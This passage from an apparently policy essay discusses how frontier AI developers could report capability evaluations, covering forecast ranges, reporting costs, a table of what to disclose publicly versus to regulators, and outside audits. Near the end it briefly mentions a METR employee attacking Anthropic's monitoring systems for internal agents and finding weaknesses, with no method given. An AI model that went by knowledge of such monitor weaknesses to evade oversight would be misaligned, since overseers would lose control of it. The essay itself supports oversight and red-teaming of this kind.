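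A developer could still game the scoring by forecasting only easy tests, or by no longer trying to improve a model's score once it fell inside the forecast interval. A regulator could address the first problem by choosing some of the tests. Solving the second requires an outside tester who can repeat the work with better elicitation.

A stronger objection is that a number like 4% looks more exact than it is. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that many forecasts give a precise date for an ability without making clear what they measure. Heron's 4% has a similar weakness, because it depends on the guess that 40 of the 120 models above the threshold would score below 60%. If the guess were 60 models, the remaining probability would be 6.5%, above the developer's limit of 5%.

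That is a good reason to publish a range, such as 3% to 8%, together with the guesses behind it. It doesn't justify going back to labels like "low risk", which depend on the same guesses but hide them, so readers can't calculate what would follow if one were wrong. A developer that gives a range should compare the top of the range with its limit. Heron would then count as above the limit until better tests narrowed the range.

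Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Belfield points out that they already hold the information he wants and that documenting it would cost a small fraction of a frontier training run. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal reports to come from setting up the process, though they don't estimate that cost.

Smaller developers have a better case, because they might need to hire people to write the reports. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal for a short reporting format, recommends measuring both how much work a report takes and how well readers understand it. Reuel and colleagues' software collects what it can from public sources because, they say, developers have historically not adopted forms that require manual entry.

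The best solution is to make the amount of reporting depend on the risk. A developer whose model is clearly weaker than one already assessed could publish a few lines explaining the comparison. Charnock and colleagues relay a similar idea for internal models, in which a company reports at length after a large jump in ability and otherwise mostly confirms its previous report. A small company with a model close to a dangerous threshold should still complete the full entry, because the company's size doesn't make the model safer.

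Finally, the most open company may attract the most criticism, because it gives critics more to examine. This has already happened to some extent with the figures Anthropic published on its research acceleration. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from investigating its own practices, in case it found something it would have to disclose.

If every developer had to fill in the same table, empty rows would be easy to see and a company would gain less by withholding information. Reuel and colleagues' website already shows missing information this way, without giving grades. Reviewers who criticise a number that one company disclosed should also mention which of its rivals disclosed none. But common rules would help more than fairer reviews, because a voluntary system will always tempt companies to publish only what makes them look good.

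### What should be public and what can stay confidential

ISED distinguishes three audiences for test results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer itself, which may need every detail to fix a problem. A developer already has its own results, so the practical question is which to share with the public and which with trusted bodies.

The public should get everything it needs to judge the reasoning, while a regulator or auditor should get everything it needs to check the facts. For most rows of the entry, this leads to a fairly clear division:

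| Item | Public | Regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Hash before testing, then the full forecast at release | Full forecast before testing |
| Test | Purpose, number of tasks and a harmless sample | All tasks and scoring instructions |
| Elicitation | Checkpoint, budget and effect on the score | Prompts, tools and transcripts |
| Result, deciding score and remaining probability | In full | The calculations behind them |
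| Runs left out | Number, version and reason | Complete results |
| Internal models | Safeguards, human review and broad differences in ability | Exact uses, computing power and degree of autonomy |
| Security | Whether it meets the developer's own commitments | Detailed protections and known weaknesses |

ISED thinks testers may have to withhold a large part of a test from the public, even if the tasks are harmless, to keep it out of future models' training data. A result could also be so alarming that publishing it would draw attackers to the model before the developer had fixed the problem. A short delay would then be reasonable if the regulator, rather than the developer, approved it and set an end date.

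Developers seem to have stronger incentives to mislead in their reports than Charnock and colleagues think. Charnock and colleagues consider these incentives weak because the law makes developers publish safety frameworks that regulators can later hold against them. But a finding that a model is above a threshold can delay a release or limit sales, and METR has already found that one of Anthropic's public risk reports understated the company's acceleration compared with the private version.

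Someone outside the company therefore has to compare the two versions. Charnock and colleagues give some encouraging examples of companies granting outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, which he probably couldn't have found from a written description.

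After such a review, the auditor should publish a short statement saying whether the public numbers match the private record and whether anything the developer withheld would probably change a reader's view of the determination. The auditor can do this without revealing a prompt, a training method or a release date.
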